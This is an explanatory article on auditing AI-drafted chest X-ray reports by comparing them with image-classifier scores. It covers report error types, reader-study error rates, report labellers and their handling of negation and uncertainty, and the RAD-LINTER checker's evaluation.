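# Checking AI-generated chest X-ray reports against image classifiers

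## What can go wrong in an AI-generated chest X-ray report?

AI systems now draft chest X-ray reports, which a radiologist corrects and signs. A draft can leave out a collapsed lung or describe fluid that isn't in the image, and such errors don't make the prose any less fluent. One safeguard compares the draft with the output of an image classifier, a separate AI model that scores the same X-ray for a fixed list of abnormalities, and alerts a radiologist when the two disagree. How much this helps depends on what reports contain and which errors are common in drafts.

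### Reports and report generators

A chest X-ray is a flat picture of everything between the front of the chest and the back. Air lets the beam through and appears black, bone stops much of it and appears white, and fluid and soft tissue appear gray. Radiologists use the picture to look for pneumonia, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), air that has leaked between the lung and chest wall (pneumothorax) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). They also check whether tubes and catheters are in the right place. Organs overlap in the picture, so it hides things that a CT scan, which takes cross-sections, would show. Americans have about 70 million chest X-rays a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Qure.ai's qXR-Detect nets six new indications cleared by the FDA* (2026).

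The report has two main parts. The findings section describes what the film shows, normal or not. According to *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), this includes the location and severity of any abnormality, the devices the patient has and any changes since earlier films. The impression is the short conclusion for the doctor who ordered the film, such as "moderate left pleural effusion, larger than on Monday". A finding, in the singular, is one observation that can be reported as present or absent.

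Most report generators are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. *TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes one. An image encoder cuts the film into patches of four by four pixels and turns them into lists of numbers, merging neighbouring patches as it goes. A text encoder also turns the patient's clinical history into lists of numbers. The model adds the two results to get one list of numbers for each of 114 topics (14 standard findings and 100 noun phrases that are common in radiology reports). A decoder then produces the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the film, the history and the text so far, and the software appends a likely token.

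Written out, the probability of a whole report with tokens w₁ to w_T is a product of these steps:

p(report | film, history) = p(w₁ | film, history) × p(w₂ | w₁, film, history) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1}, film, history)

Training raises this number for reports that radiologists wrote, so a phrase scores well if it is what a radiologist would have written about such a film. That usually matches what the film shows, but it can differ. TransXplainRRG's training also rewards correct labels for the 14 findings, with equal weight.

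One of Mondal and colleagues' test cases shows several of the resulting oddities. A doctor had asked about a PICC line, a thin catheter that runs from an arm vein towards the heart. The radiologist's report described the line and the position of its tip. The model's draft opened with a comparison to "the previous radiograph", though the model never receives earlier films. It then described a pacemaker and left out the PICC line. The pacemaker was real. The radiologist had called the rest of the film unchanged, and perhaps didn't mention the pacemaker because it wasn't new.

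### Classifiers and how to score them

An image classifier does a narrower job. It takes an X-ray and returns only a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each finding on a list that its developers fixed in advance. Lists of 14 are common in research because the labels for MIMIC-CXR, a public archive of some 377,000 chest X-ray images, have 14 categories. A finding counts as present if its score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose a classifier gives pleural effusion 0.81, cardiomegaly 0.46 and pneumothorax 0.07. With a threshold of 0.5, only the effusion counts as present. With a threshold of 0.4, the heart counts as enlarged too. Lower thresholds catch more real disease but also cause more false alarms, so someone has to choose the balance. A finding that isn't on the list gets no score. A score for effusion also doesn't show which side the fluid is on, how much there is or whether it is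 new, unless the developers gave those questions their own entries.

Researchers score classifiers and report generators with the same few measures, which all come from one small table of counts. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, supply a real one. They ran five report generators on the films of 478 emergency patients in Seoul who had a chest CT on the same day, and used the CT as the reference standard, the judgement that counts as the truth. For AIRead, a proprietary generator from the Korean company Soombit.ai, the counts for pleural effusion were:

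| | CT shows effusion | CT shows no effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Draft affirms effusion | 138 | 22 |
| Draft does not affirm it | 64 | 254 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the finding whom the system correctly identifies, here 138 of 202, or 68%. Specificity is the share of patients without the finding whom the system correctly identifies as not having it, here 254 of 276, or 92%. Precision is the share of positive calls that are correct, here 138 of 160, or 86%. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). It is 0.76 here, and is high only when both are high. For a list of findings, macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual findings, so rare findings count as much as common ones, while micro F1 pools the counts across findings before calculating a single score.

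Precision depends directly on how common the finding is, unlike sensitivity and specificity. In the Seoul group, 42% of patients had an effusion. In a group where 5% had one, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of about 31%.

The AI-generated reports had a sensitivity of 68%, compared with 43% for the radiologists' own reports on the same films. Some of the misses aren't reading errors, because CT shows small effusions that a film can't. The radiologists in Seoul also wrote very short reports (the median was five words) and may have left out things they saw.

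### The kinds of error

Schemes for sorting report errors differ in detail but include mostly the same kinds of error. In the table below, the example of an unsupported effusion follows one in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (2026), which tests language models as graders of reports. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* singles out the harm listed for reporting a finding on the wrong side.

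| Error | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | The draft reads "no pneumothorax"; the film shows one | The patient waits for urgent treatment |
| Unsupported finding | The draft describes a small left effusion; the film shows none | Needless scans or treatment, or a wrong diagnosis |
| Wrong side or place | The draft puts a right pneumothorax on the left | A doctor operates on the wrong side of the chest |
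| Wrong severity | The draft calls a large effusion small | Doctors put off draining it |
| Wrong device position | The draft puts a feeding tube in the stomach; its tip is in the airway | Nurses start a feed into the lung |
| False comparison | The draft calls an opacity "unchanged" when it has grown, or with no earlier film to go by | Doctors overlook a patient who is getting worse |

People outside radiology would call an unsupported finding a hallucination, but researchers use that word in more than one sense. Lim and colleagues use it only for content that nobody could derive from a single frontal film, such as the patient's history or a comparison with an earlier study, so a false pneumothorax doesn't count. Their hallucination rates, from 0.3% of ratings for AIRead to 17.4% for Microsoft's MAIRA-2, are therefore a poor guide to how often drafts describe disease that isn't there.

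Reports can also get the degree of certainty wrong, sometimes after the first draft. Mondal and colleagues used general-purpose language models to tidy their drafts. GPT-4 Turbo changed "no significant change" in pulmonary edema, meaning the fluid in the lungs was still there, to "no pulmonary edema". Llama-3-8B stated effusion, collapse and aspiration as facts when the draft said only that an opacity might reflect one of them. The paper reports that 88 of 100 GPT-4 Turbo summaries were error-free, but that score covers only the rewriting step and doesn't measure whether the drafts matched the X-rays.

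Many errors are harmless. For *RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark of reports with planted errors, four radiologists marked errors in chest and abdominal reports without knowing which ones the researchers had planted. They marked 1,582 errors and rated 29% as clinically significant (about 35% for the chest reports). The researchers had intended every planted error to be significant, but the radiologists rated 71% of the hallucinated findings as insignificant. Because the errors were planted, these figures don't show how often any kind of error occurs naturally. They do suggest that a raw error count overstates the danger and that a hallucinated finding is often harmless.

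### How often radiologists find errors in drafts

Four reader studies from 2025 and 2026 put a number on serious errors, and the numbers run from under 5% to nearly half.

Mondal and colleagues had a radiologist sort 100 TransXplainRRG drafts by the risk they posed to the patient. Sharma and colleagues, from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, tested MAIRA-X, which they had trained on 2.4 million Mayo studies. Nine radiologists, three to each study, rated drafts and original reports blind. Lim and colleagues had three thoracic radiologists blindly rate six reports for every film, five from generators and one from the hospital's own radiologists. They used RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer review scale, whose worst grade is an unacceptable and clinically significant miss. For *CPVB-RG* (2026), one radiologist assessed 135 drafts and two others reviewed the assessments. The researchers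 chose those cases to cover 14 categories of observation, so the mix differs from what a hospital would see.

| Report generator | Films | What counts as a serious error | Drafts | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransXplainRRG | 100 | Immediate risk to the patient | 48% | no comparison |
| CPVB-RG | 135 | Wrong statement or important omission | 10.4% | no comparison |
| MAIRA-X | 561 | Critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
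| AIRead | 478 | Worst RADPEER grade | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| MedGemma (Google DeepMind) | 478 | Worst RADPEER grade | 16.8% | 13.9% |
| MAIRA-2 (Microsoft) | 478 | Worst RADPEER grade | 24.5% | 13.9% |
| MedVersa (Harvard) | 478 | Worst RADPEER grade | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| Lingshu (Alibaba) | 478 | Worst RADPEER grade | 43.0% | 13.9% |

Differences in case mix alone could explain much of the variation between studies in the table, so it should not be read as a ranking. Only five of the 100 TransXplainRRG films had normal reports, and many of the patients had tubes or catheters, which the model often failed to list in full. When the radiologist disregarded devices, the share of drafts with an immediate risk fell from 48% to 36%, and the share with no risk rose from 34% to 50%. MAIRA-X, by contrast, was tested at the institution whose reports it was trained on, which gave it an advantage.

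The inputs also matter. MAIRA-2's developers built it to use earlier films and reports, but Lim and colleagues gave it only a single frontal film. Mondal and colleagues also ran it without earlier studies, and its macro F1 was 0.229 on their test set, compared with the 0.416 its developers had reported on a larger one. A model that has learned to compare studies may well make up a comparison when it has no earlier study, which would fit MAIRA-2's hallucination rate in Seoul, the highest of the five.

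AIRead's result is the most striking because its drafts did better than the hospital's own reports. One of the paper's authors works for Soombit.ai, though the raters didn't know which report was which. The human baseline may also be unusually weak. A doctors' strike overloaded the hospital's senior radiologists for part of the period, and before that, residents read most of the films.

Missed findings seem to be the larger problem in the better systems. In the Mayo study, 12.7% of drafts had at least one omission, compared with 8.0% of the original reports. Errors within an existing sentence were nearly as common in the originals (11.0%) as in the drafts (12.3%). MAIRA-X was also weak at recognising misplaced tubes and catheters, and Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check every device position on the image themselves. In Seoul, CT showed a pneumothorax in nine patients. AIRead's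 drafts and the radiologists' reports each caught seven, MAIRA-2's drafts five, MedVersa's four, MedGemma's two and Lingshu's none. Lingshu's result points to a problem, but nine cases are too few to rank the others.

Unsupported findings vary even more from one generator to the next. MedGemma's drafts, which ran to a median of 275 words, affirmed a lung opacity in 116 of the 221 patients whose CT showed none. Lingshu's did so in 24. But Lingshu's drafts also caught only 16% of the real opacities, where MedGemma's caught 77%. (Lim and colleagues used a report labeller, software that turns report text into a list of findings, to get these counts, so some of the errors may be the labeller's.)

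All of these rates depend on the judgement of radiologists, who disagree a lot. When a second radiologist sorted the TransXplainRRG drafts into the same risk categories, the two agreed on 55% of them. In the Mayo study, more than 80% of errors were flagged by only one of the three reviewers. The three most senior radiologists then looked again at every case that anyone had called critical, and by majority vote the rates fell to 3.1% for drafts and 1.2% for original reports. The ratio of the draft rate to the original rate rose from 1.5 to about 2.5.

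When studies ask raters whether a report is acceptable, rather than count its errors, AI drafts tend to score close to human reports. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a Korean experiment in which seven thoracic radiologists accepted more than 85% of a model's reports across three clinical settings. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a larger chest X-ray study in which raters accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They judged that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports missed findings.

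### Drafting tools in clinics

An error in a draft harms nobody if the radiologist catches it. The best evidence from live care comes from Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, which built its own drafting tool. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) covers 11,980 readings in which radiologists worked from a draft. Documentation was 15.5% more efficient, and radiologists who rated the reports found no change in clinical accuracy.

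There are hints, though, that readers rely on the draft's findings. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes an experiment in which five radiologists read 758 films, taking 34.2 seconds per film without AIRead's drafts and 19.8 seconds with them. MedImaging's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* shows that the five also became more alike. Their sensitivities ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% without drafts and from 71.1% to 80.8% with them, a clear gain for the weakest. But the best specificity in the group fell from 93.4% to 87.3%. This is about what you would expect if careful readers had started to accept some of the drafts' false findings, although the ranges alone can't prove it.

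In the United States, companies can't sell tools that draft reports straight from the image until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises them. Palmer (2026) reported in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that the agency had authorised none by late June 2026. Practices were already using such tools in research studies with the approval of an ethics board.

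Several companies do have a breakthrough device designation. Cognita received one in March 2026, apparently the first for a generative model in radiology (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc followed in June with a tool called First Read. The company is aiming for drafts that cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*), but Palmer notes that the designation applies to detecting and describing four life-threatening ones. Harrison.ai announced its designation in late November.

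The designation gives a company more regular contact with the FDA, some flexibility in trial design, and prioritized review of its product. It is not clearance, and it doesn't mean the FDA has found the product safe or effective. Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes the drafting software as investigational and uncleared, and adds that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have announced a clearance for a tool of this kind.

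Two neighbouring kinds of product are on firmer ground. The FDA does clear software that detects and marks abnormalities on a film without writing the report. DeepHealth's chest X-ray tool got through in September, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). And HOPPR has been selling a tool since June that assembles draft text from findings supplied by other AI models, as Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes. (Comparing one of those drafts with the very models that supplied its findings would test little beyond the wording.)

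Detection tools are easier to validate than tools that draft reports, because a developer can test them one finding at a time. A draft report can mention any of thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and a history. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that testing every one "would be infeasible".

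## How is a report compared with an image classifier, step by step?

A classifier check copes with the thousands of findings a report could mention by ignoring most of them. It works through a short fixed list, one finding at a time, in four steps:

1. A report labeller turns the draft's text into a list of findings, each marked affirmed, uncertain, denied or not mentioned.
2. An image classifier gives each finding on its own list a score, from the X-ray alone.
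3. The software compares the label with the score for each finding that both lists contain.
4. For each finding it passes the draft, flags a disagreement, or defers to a radiologist because the score is too close to the middle to be useful.

Here is an invented draft:

> Small left pleural effusion. Left basal opacity may represent atelectasis. No evidence of focal consolidation, pulmonary edema or pneumothorax.

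Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung. Consolidation is lung filled with fluid or pus instead of air. Suppose the classifier covers four findings and the software uses common conventions, explained in the next few paragraphs.

| Finding | Label from the draft | Classifier score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | Affirmed | 0.91 | Pass |
| Atelectasis | Uncertain ("may represent") | 0.84 | Pass |
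| Pneumothorax | Denied | 0.86 | Flag |
| Cardiomegaly | Not mentioned | 0.64 | Defer |

The draft and the classifier agree about the effusion but disagree about the pneumothorax, so a radiologist should look at the film again. The draft may have missed a pneumothorax, or the classifier may have given a high score to a skin fold. The draft also reports no consolidation or edema, but the check can't test those statements because this classifier has no score for either finding.

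The outcomes for atelectasis and the heart are less reliable because they depend on how the software treats findings that the report hedges or doesn't mention. Other reasonable choices would reverse these outcomes.

### The pass rule

Warr, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Control for Radiology Report Generation Models via Auxiliary Auditing Components*, appear to have been the first to set out this audit for generated reports. For a given finding, let C_T be the label from the report's text (1 for present, 0 for absent) and C_I the classifier's label for the image. The report passes for that finding if

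C_T = C_I and p(C_I | image) ≥ t

Here p is the classifier's confidence in its own label, and t is a threshold chosen in advance. For a classifier that gives a single score s, the confidence is s when the label is "present" and 1 − s when the label is "absent". So with t = 0.8, a finding that the draft affirms passes only if s is at least 0.8, and a finding that it denies passes only if s is at most 0.2. A finding with a score of 0.64 can't pass whether the draft affirms or denies it.

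The rule requires a yes or no from the text, but a labeller produces four states, so Warr and colleagues count "uncertain" as present and "not mentioned" as absent. Atelectasis therefore passes in the example, with both labels 1 and a confidence of 0.84. Pneumothorax fails because the labels differ. Cardiomegaly also fails, because the draft doesn't mention it (0) and the classifier labels it 1, though with a confidence of only 0.64.

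In the equation, those two failures both lead to human review, with no distinction between them. The paper's diagram separates them into a flag for a disagreement and a deferral when the classifier's confidence is below t. Keeping them separate seems useful in practice, because a flag on pneumothorax gives the radiologist something specific to look for, whereas a deferral on the heart only means that the classifier wasn't confident enough to check that finding. A pass covers only one finding, so the example draft passes for effusion even though its statement about pneumothorax may be dangerously wrong.

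Warr and colleagues tried the rule on drafts from GenX, a report generator they built themselves, with a separate small classifier for each of five findings. Drafts that passed were more accurate on average than unfiltered ones. One of the drafts they print shows how much the result depends on the labelling step. The radiologist had reported a new, small left pleural effusion, but GenX's draft for the same film had "no definite pleural effusion or pneumothorax". If the labeller marks this as a denial, a high effusion score from the classifier correctly flags the draft. If the labeller treats "no definite" as a hedge and marks the effusion uncertain, the rule counts it as present, and a high score passes the draft despite the missed effusion.

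### How software turns a report into labels

The simplest labellers search for the name of a finding and then for a word like "no" nearby. An early version of NegEx, a widely used tool of this kind, searched no more than five words away. *NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that it labels incorrectly: "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion". "Clear of" applies to all three findings, but "effusion" is too far from "clear", so the software marks it as present.

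The invented draft has the same problem. "Pneumothorax" is the sixth word after "no evidence of", so a labeller with a five-word window would mark it as affirmed. That label would match the score of 0.86, and the draft would pass despite containing the kind of error the check is meant to catch.

NegBio, the labeller that Peng and colleagues built, parses the grammar of each sentence and follows the links between words, so it can handle long lists. They tested it on OpenI, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports from Indiana University. When the software ignored negation and uncertainty, only 13.8% of the findings it extracted as positive were correct, because radiologists spend much of a report on what isn't there. Precision rose to 77.2% with NegEx and 89.8% with NegBio. NegBio still made mistakes on phrases with no verb, which are common in radiology, and on double negatives such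 as "cannot exclude".

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) handled "cannot exclude" by changing the order of the rules. In the first of three stages, its labeller finds mentions of 14 categories, using a long list of phrases that radiologists compiled. In the second, it tests each mention for uncertainty, then for negation, then for uncertainty again, and counts the mention as affirmed if no rule matches. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" matches an uncertainty rule in the first test, before the word "exclude" can trigger a negation rule.

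The last stage combines the mentions into one label per finding. One affirmed mention outweighs any number of uncertain ones, and an uncertain mention outweighs a denial. This is sensible when a report first expresses doubt about a finding and later confirms it. But if a draft denies a pneumothorax in one sentence and describes one in the next, the label is "affirmed", and the comparison doesn't show the contradiction.

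CheXbert, the labeller that Warr and colleagues used, replaces the rules with a trained language model. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) built it by adding 14 output layers, one for each category, to BERT, a small model that turns text into numbers. They trained it first on about 190,000 reports labelled by the CheXpert rules, and then on 1,000 that radiologists had labelled by hand. They also translated the hand-labelled reports into German and back, to give the model more ways of wording the same thing. On 687 reports from another hospital, CheXbert's average F1 was 0.798, against 0.743 for the CheXpert rules and 0.805 for a radiologist.

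The paper's examples of mistakes by the CheXpert rules show what such mistakes would do to a check:

| Wording in the report | Label from the CheXpert rules | Correct label | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" | Fracture affirmed | Denied | False flag if the fracture score is low, missed error if it is high |
| "heart is mildly enlarged" | Cardiomegaly not mentioned | Affirmed | False flag if the score is high |
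| "pneumonia is completely resolved" | Pneumonia affirmed | Denied | False flag if the score is low |
| "consolidation cannot be entirely excluded" | Consolidation affirmed | Uncertain | Depends on how the check treats uncertainty |

The second row has a mundane cause. The rules looked for "the heart" and "heart size" but not for "heart" alone.

All these labellers discard most of what a report contains. For example, they give "small left pleural effusion" and "massive right pleural effusion" the same label. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) keeps more detail. Radiologists marked up 600 reports for it, tagging each word or phrase as anatomy or as an observation that is definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. They then linked the phrases, so that "small" modifies "effusion" and an opacity is "suggestive of" atelectasis. A model trained on their work tagged phrases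 with an F1 of 0.94 on reports from one hospital and 0.91 on reports from another, and linked them with an F1 of 0.82 and 0.73 respectively. RadGraph isn't tied to a fixed list of findings, which is useful for studying reports, but it means somebody has to map its phrases onto the classifier's list before comparing the two. Most classifiers also have no score for details such as "small" or "left", so those details can't be compared.

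The newest labellers are general language models, either prompted or given further training. Many hospitals can't send patient reports to an outside company, so there is demand for models small enough to run on site. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ChestPheNoT*, trained one with three billion parameters and compared it with older tools on reports that people had labelled. These are F1 scores for findings that the report affirms:

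| Labeller | 685 MIMIC-CXR reports | 200 reports from the US National Institutes of Health |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 88.1 | 82.6 |
| CheXpert rules | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| ChestPheNoT (3 billion parameters) | 84.2 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted with one example | 72.4 | 71.1 |

CheXbert is still the best on MIMIC-CXR, but ChestPheNoT has a small lead at the other institution, even though it learned from CheXbert's labels. A larger general model that is only prompted does much worse than either. ChestPheNoT also copies out the sentence each label is based on, so a radiologist who gets a flag can see immediately whether the labeller misread the draft.

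Every system whose results Yu and colleagues broke down by status performed worst on uncertainty. *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) also reported a lower range of F1 scores for detecting uncertainty (0.353 to 0.725, depending on the finding) than for negation (0.624 to 0.981). In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, GPT-4o extracted labels from arm X-ray reports with at least 98% accuracy but found only some of the uncertain cases that people had identified.

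More recent models may well do better, but agreement among them doesn't prove they are correct. *Med-AR* (2026) ran seven language models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 1,000 chest reports. It had no expert labels to score them against, and it points out that an error all seven share would go unnoticed.

The comparison also requires choosing which section of the report to label. The CheXpert rules work on the impression, while Warr and colleagues used the findings section. If a draft mentions an enlarged heart in the findings but not in the impression, a check that labels only the impression would wrongly flag an omission.

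### What counts as a yes?

Even with a perfect labeller, the software needs rules for how to treat "possible effusion" and how to treat a draft that doesn't mention effusion.

| Label from the draft | Convention | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Count as present | Pass | Flag as unsupported |
| Uncertain | Count as absent | Flag as missed | Pass |
| Not mentioned | Count as absent | Flag as missed | Pass |
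| Not mentioned | Leave out of the comparison | No check | No check |

For an uncertain finding, the two conventions always give opposite results. In the example, the draft's "may represent atelectasis" passes under the first convention and triggers a flag under the second.

This matters more for some findings than for others. In the roughly 188,000 studies that Irvin and colleagues labelled for training, 6.8% of reports affirmed consolidation and 12.8% were uncertain about it. Counting uncertain as present nearly triples the number of reports with consolidation and more than quadruples the number with pneumonia. The number with pleural effusion rises by only about an eighth, because radiologists are usually willing to say whether fluid is present.

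Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, tested both conventions on 500 studies by scoring labels taken from the reports against labels from radiologists who had looked only at the films. With CheXbert as the labeller, F1 for atelectasis was 0.30 when "uncertain" meant absent and 0.51 when it meant present. For effusion it was 0.66 both ways. So a radiologist who writes "possible atelectasis" is often describing something that other radiologists can see, and counting the hedge as a denial would lose that information. It's less clear that this applies to AI-generated drafts, because a report generator learns its hedges from the way radiologists write but may not use them on the same films.

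Treating all hedges the same way is crude. The prompt in *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* counts "possible", "likely" and "cannot exclude" all as disease, though a doctor would act on "likely pneumonia" and might well ignore "cannot exclude pneumonia". Some statements labelled uncertain express no doubt. Irvin and colleagues label "heart size is stable" uncertain because the sentence doesn't indicate whether the heart was already enlarged. About two thirds of the evidence that ChestPheNoT cited for uncertain findings was language like "stable" or "unchanged". A check that counts uncertain findings as present would treat "heart size is stable" as a claim that the heart is enlarged.

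In borderline cases, the hedge is right. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) gives the example of a heart at the upper limit of normal size. The radiologist writing the report may mention it with a caveat, while a radiologist labelling the film for research tends to leave it out. Neither has made a mistake, but a check with a hard cut-off has to count one as positive and the other as negative.

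Reports leave a finding unmentioned more often than they describe it as uncertain. In the CheXpert reports that Smit and colleagues used, 80% of impressions didn't mention the size of the heart, and only 4% ruled out enlargement. Almost every "absent" label for cardiomegaly would therefore come from an impression that didn't mention it. For pneumothorax, 64% of impressions didn't mention it and 25% ruled it out, presumably because it's urgent enough for radiologists to record its absence.

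Treating a finding as absent because the report doesn't mention it can cause many errors. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared one radiologist's labels for 500 report impressions with five other radiologists' labels for the corresponding X-rays. In 101 of the 500 cases, the X-ray showed an enlarged heart but the label from the report was negative. Many of the patients were in intensive care, where they may have an X-ray every day and radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed. Another 100 disagreements concerned lung opacity. The researchers suspect these arose because the labelling instructions told the radiologist reading the reports to mark only the most specific finding. A report that affirmed edema was therefore left blank for "lung opacity", even though edema is one kind of opacity.

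A check can avoid the second problem by recording which findings include others, so that an affirmed edema also counts as an affirmed opacity. The first problem, findings the draft doesn't mention, has no technical fix. One option is to flag a draft that doesn't mention a probable pneumothorax but not one that doesn't mention a slightly large heart. Another is for the flag to distinguish "denied" from "not mentioned", since a denied pneumothorax is a stronger reason to stop than an unmentioned heart finding.

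### RAD-LINTER

*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) provides the most careful test of the comparison step so far. It presents RAD-LINTER, a checker in which one language model does both the labelling and the comparison. A ready-made image classifier from the public library TorchXRayVision scores nine findings: atelectasis, consolidation, pneumothorax, edema, effusion, pneumonia, cardiomegaly, nodule and mass. The software adds these scores as text before the report. The language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, receives this text but not the X-ray image. It returns a verdict, the type of disagreement and the finding concerned.

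A score of 0.6 or more counts as high and a score of 0.2 or less as low. The classifier's developers rescaled its output so that 0.5 is its own dividing line between present and absent, so 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of disease. The flags follow from this table:

| State in the report | Score 0.6 or more | Score between 0.2 and 0.6 | Score 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | No flag | No flag | Contradiction |
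| Uncertain | Hedging | No flag | No flag |
| Denied | Omission | No flag | No flag |
| Not mentioned | Omission | No flag | No flag |

An uncertain finding gets a flag in the same situations as a denied one, but the flag has a different name. Warr and colleagues used the opposite convention. For the invented draft, the table gives a hedging flag for atelectasis and omission flags for pneumothorax and the heart, whereas the earlier rule gave one flag and one deferral. Cheng and colleagues call their treatment of uncertainty a convention for the test, not a clinical rule.

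#### Groups of four

Such a checker is hard to test. Cheng and colleagues first tried inserting errors into reports and counting how many the checker found. But a model that received only the report, without the classifier's scores, reached an F1 of 90.5. The edits had evidently left traces in the text, so a checker could do well without comparing the report with the scores.

Their second design leaves the reports alone and changes the scores beside them. Each group has two real reports and two real sets of scores, which differ on one target finding:

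| | High atelectasis score | Low atelectasis score |
|---|---|---|
| Report A: "no atelectasis" | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Report B: "atelectasis is present" | Consistent | Inconsistent |

Both sets of scores are compatible with both reports on the other eight findings, so only the target can cause a flag. Now take a checker that ignores the scores. It has to give report A the same answer twice, and one of those answers is wrong. The same goes for report B, so it gets exactly two of the four pairs right. A checker that ignores the report runs into the same problem with the columns. Either way it scores 50% on pairs and never gets a whole group right. (Tossing a coin for each pair would at least get a whole group right one time in sixteen.)

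If report A affirms nothing and some score is high, a checker can still guess that something is probably wrong without matching any finding to its score. Cheng and colleagues built a simple model that used only summaries, such as the number of affirmed findings and the highest score. It got 94.0% of pairs right in groups where report A affirmed nothing, but 56.3% where report A affirmed some other finding. RAD-LINTER got 98.3% right in the latter groups, so it does seem to match findings with scores.

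#### Results

The reports came from OpenI, with 2,520 patients for training and 1,079 for testing. The researchers trained the language model on 1,816 pairs and compared it with a rule checker, which searched for keywords and for signs of negation or doubt within 50 characters of each keyword. Both received the same reports and scores. The main test had 131 groups (524 pairs), taken only from reports to which two automatic labellers gave the same labels. A second test, without that filter, had 181 groups.

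| Checker | Main test, pairs correct | Main test, whole groups correct | No agreement filter, pairs correct | No agreement filter, whole groups correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-LINTER | 98.5% | 94.4% | 93.4% | 81.4% |
| Keyword rules | 80.5% | 56.5% | 75.3% | 47.0% |
| Same language model without the training | 52.7% | 0% | 50.8% | 0% |

The untrained model was close to chance because it flagged most pairs, whether or not they were consistent. In the main test, it flagged 224 of the 262 inconsistent pairs and 210 of the 262 consistent ones. The model is very small by 2026 standards, so this result is little evidence of what a large model could do with the same prompt.

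The rules were about as accurate as RAD-LINTER when the score was high and the report described the finding as absent or didn't mention it. In that category, the rules were right 98.2% of the time and RAD-LINTER 97.4%. The rules did worse than RAD-LINTER when the checker had to interpret the report's wording about a finding. On hedged findings with a high score, the rules were right 64.7% of the time and RAD-LINTER 98.0%. The rules also raised many more false alarms, flagging 24.4% of the consistent pairs, compared with 0.6% for RAD-LINTER.

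Some of those failures probably come from the 50-character window. In the invented draft, "No" starts 55 characters before "pneumothorax", so this checker would miss the denial, as NegEx would.

But the keyword lists, which the paper prints in full, suggest that the rules were a fairly weak baseline. They count "opacity" as a sign of a mass and "fluid" as a sign of effusion, so "fluid overload", which is on the edema list, would count towards effusion as well. The correct answers came from a different set of rules with tidier lists. RAD-LINTER was trained on thousands of labels produced by this second set, but the rule checker wasn't. A rule checker built on the second set would have scored 100% by definition. The experiment shows that a small trained model can learn a labelling convention and apply it very reliably to new reports. It doesn't show that language models beat rules in general,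 nor do Cheng and colleagues claim this.

#### How far the results reach

No clinician checked the labels. The second labeller, a larger language model, was told to follow the same conventions as the first, so the two may both be wrong even where they agree. Their labels matched on all nine findings in 74.8% of reports, but in only 53.7% of the reports that affirmed or hedged at least one finding, where labelling is difficult.

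Because of the balanced design, every report in the test was paired with scores from other patients' films. The target finding always had a clearly high or clearly low score, and each pair contained at most one disagreement. A real draft can have several disagreements and many scores in the middle.

The range of findings is narrow too. Of the 131 groups in the main test, 99 concerned cardiomegaly or atelectasis, and only 17 pairs tested hedged wording. Neither test had any pneumothorax groups, so the results don't show how well the check works on the finding people most want it to catch. Radiologists wrote all the reports. Generated drafts may be easier to label, because their wording is more uniform, or harder, because they contain oddities a radiologist wouldn't write.

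Two details of the procedure may have slightly inflated the result. The first training recipe scored between 51% and 59% on the main test, below the keyword rules, and the researchers revised it after seeing those scores. They compared the new recipes on separate data, so the effect is probably small. OpenI also contains many word-for-word duplicates (3,599 reports but only 2,842 distinct texts), and nobody checked whether some of the test reports had also appeared in training.

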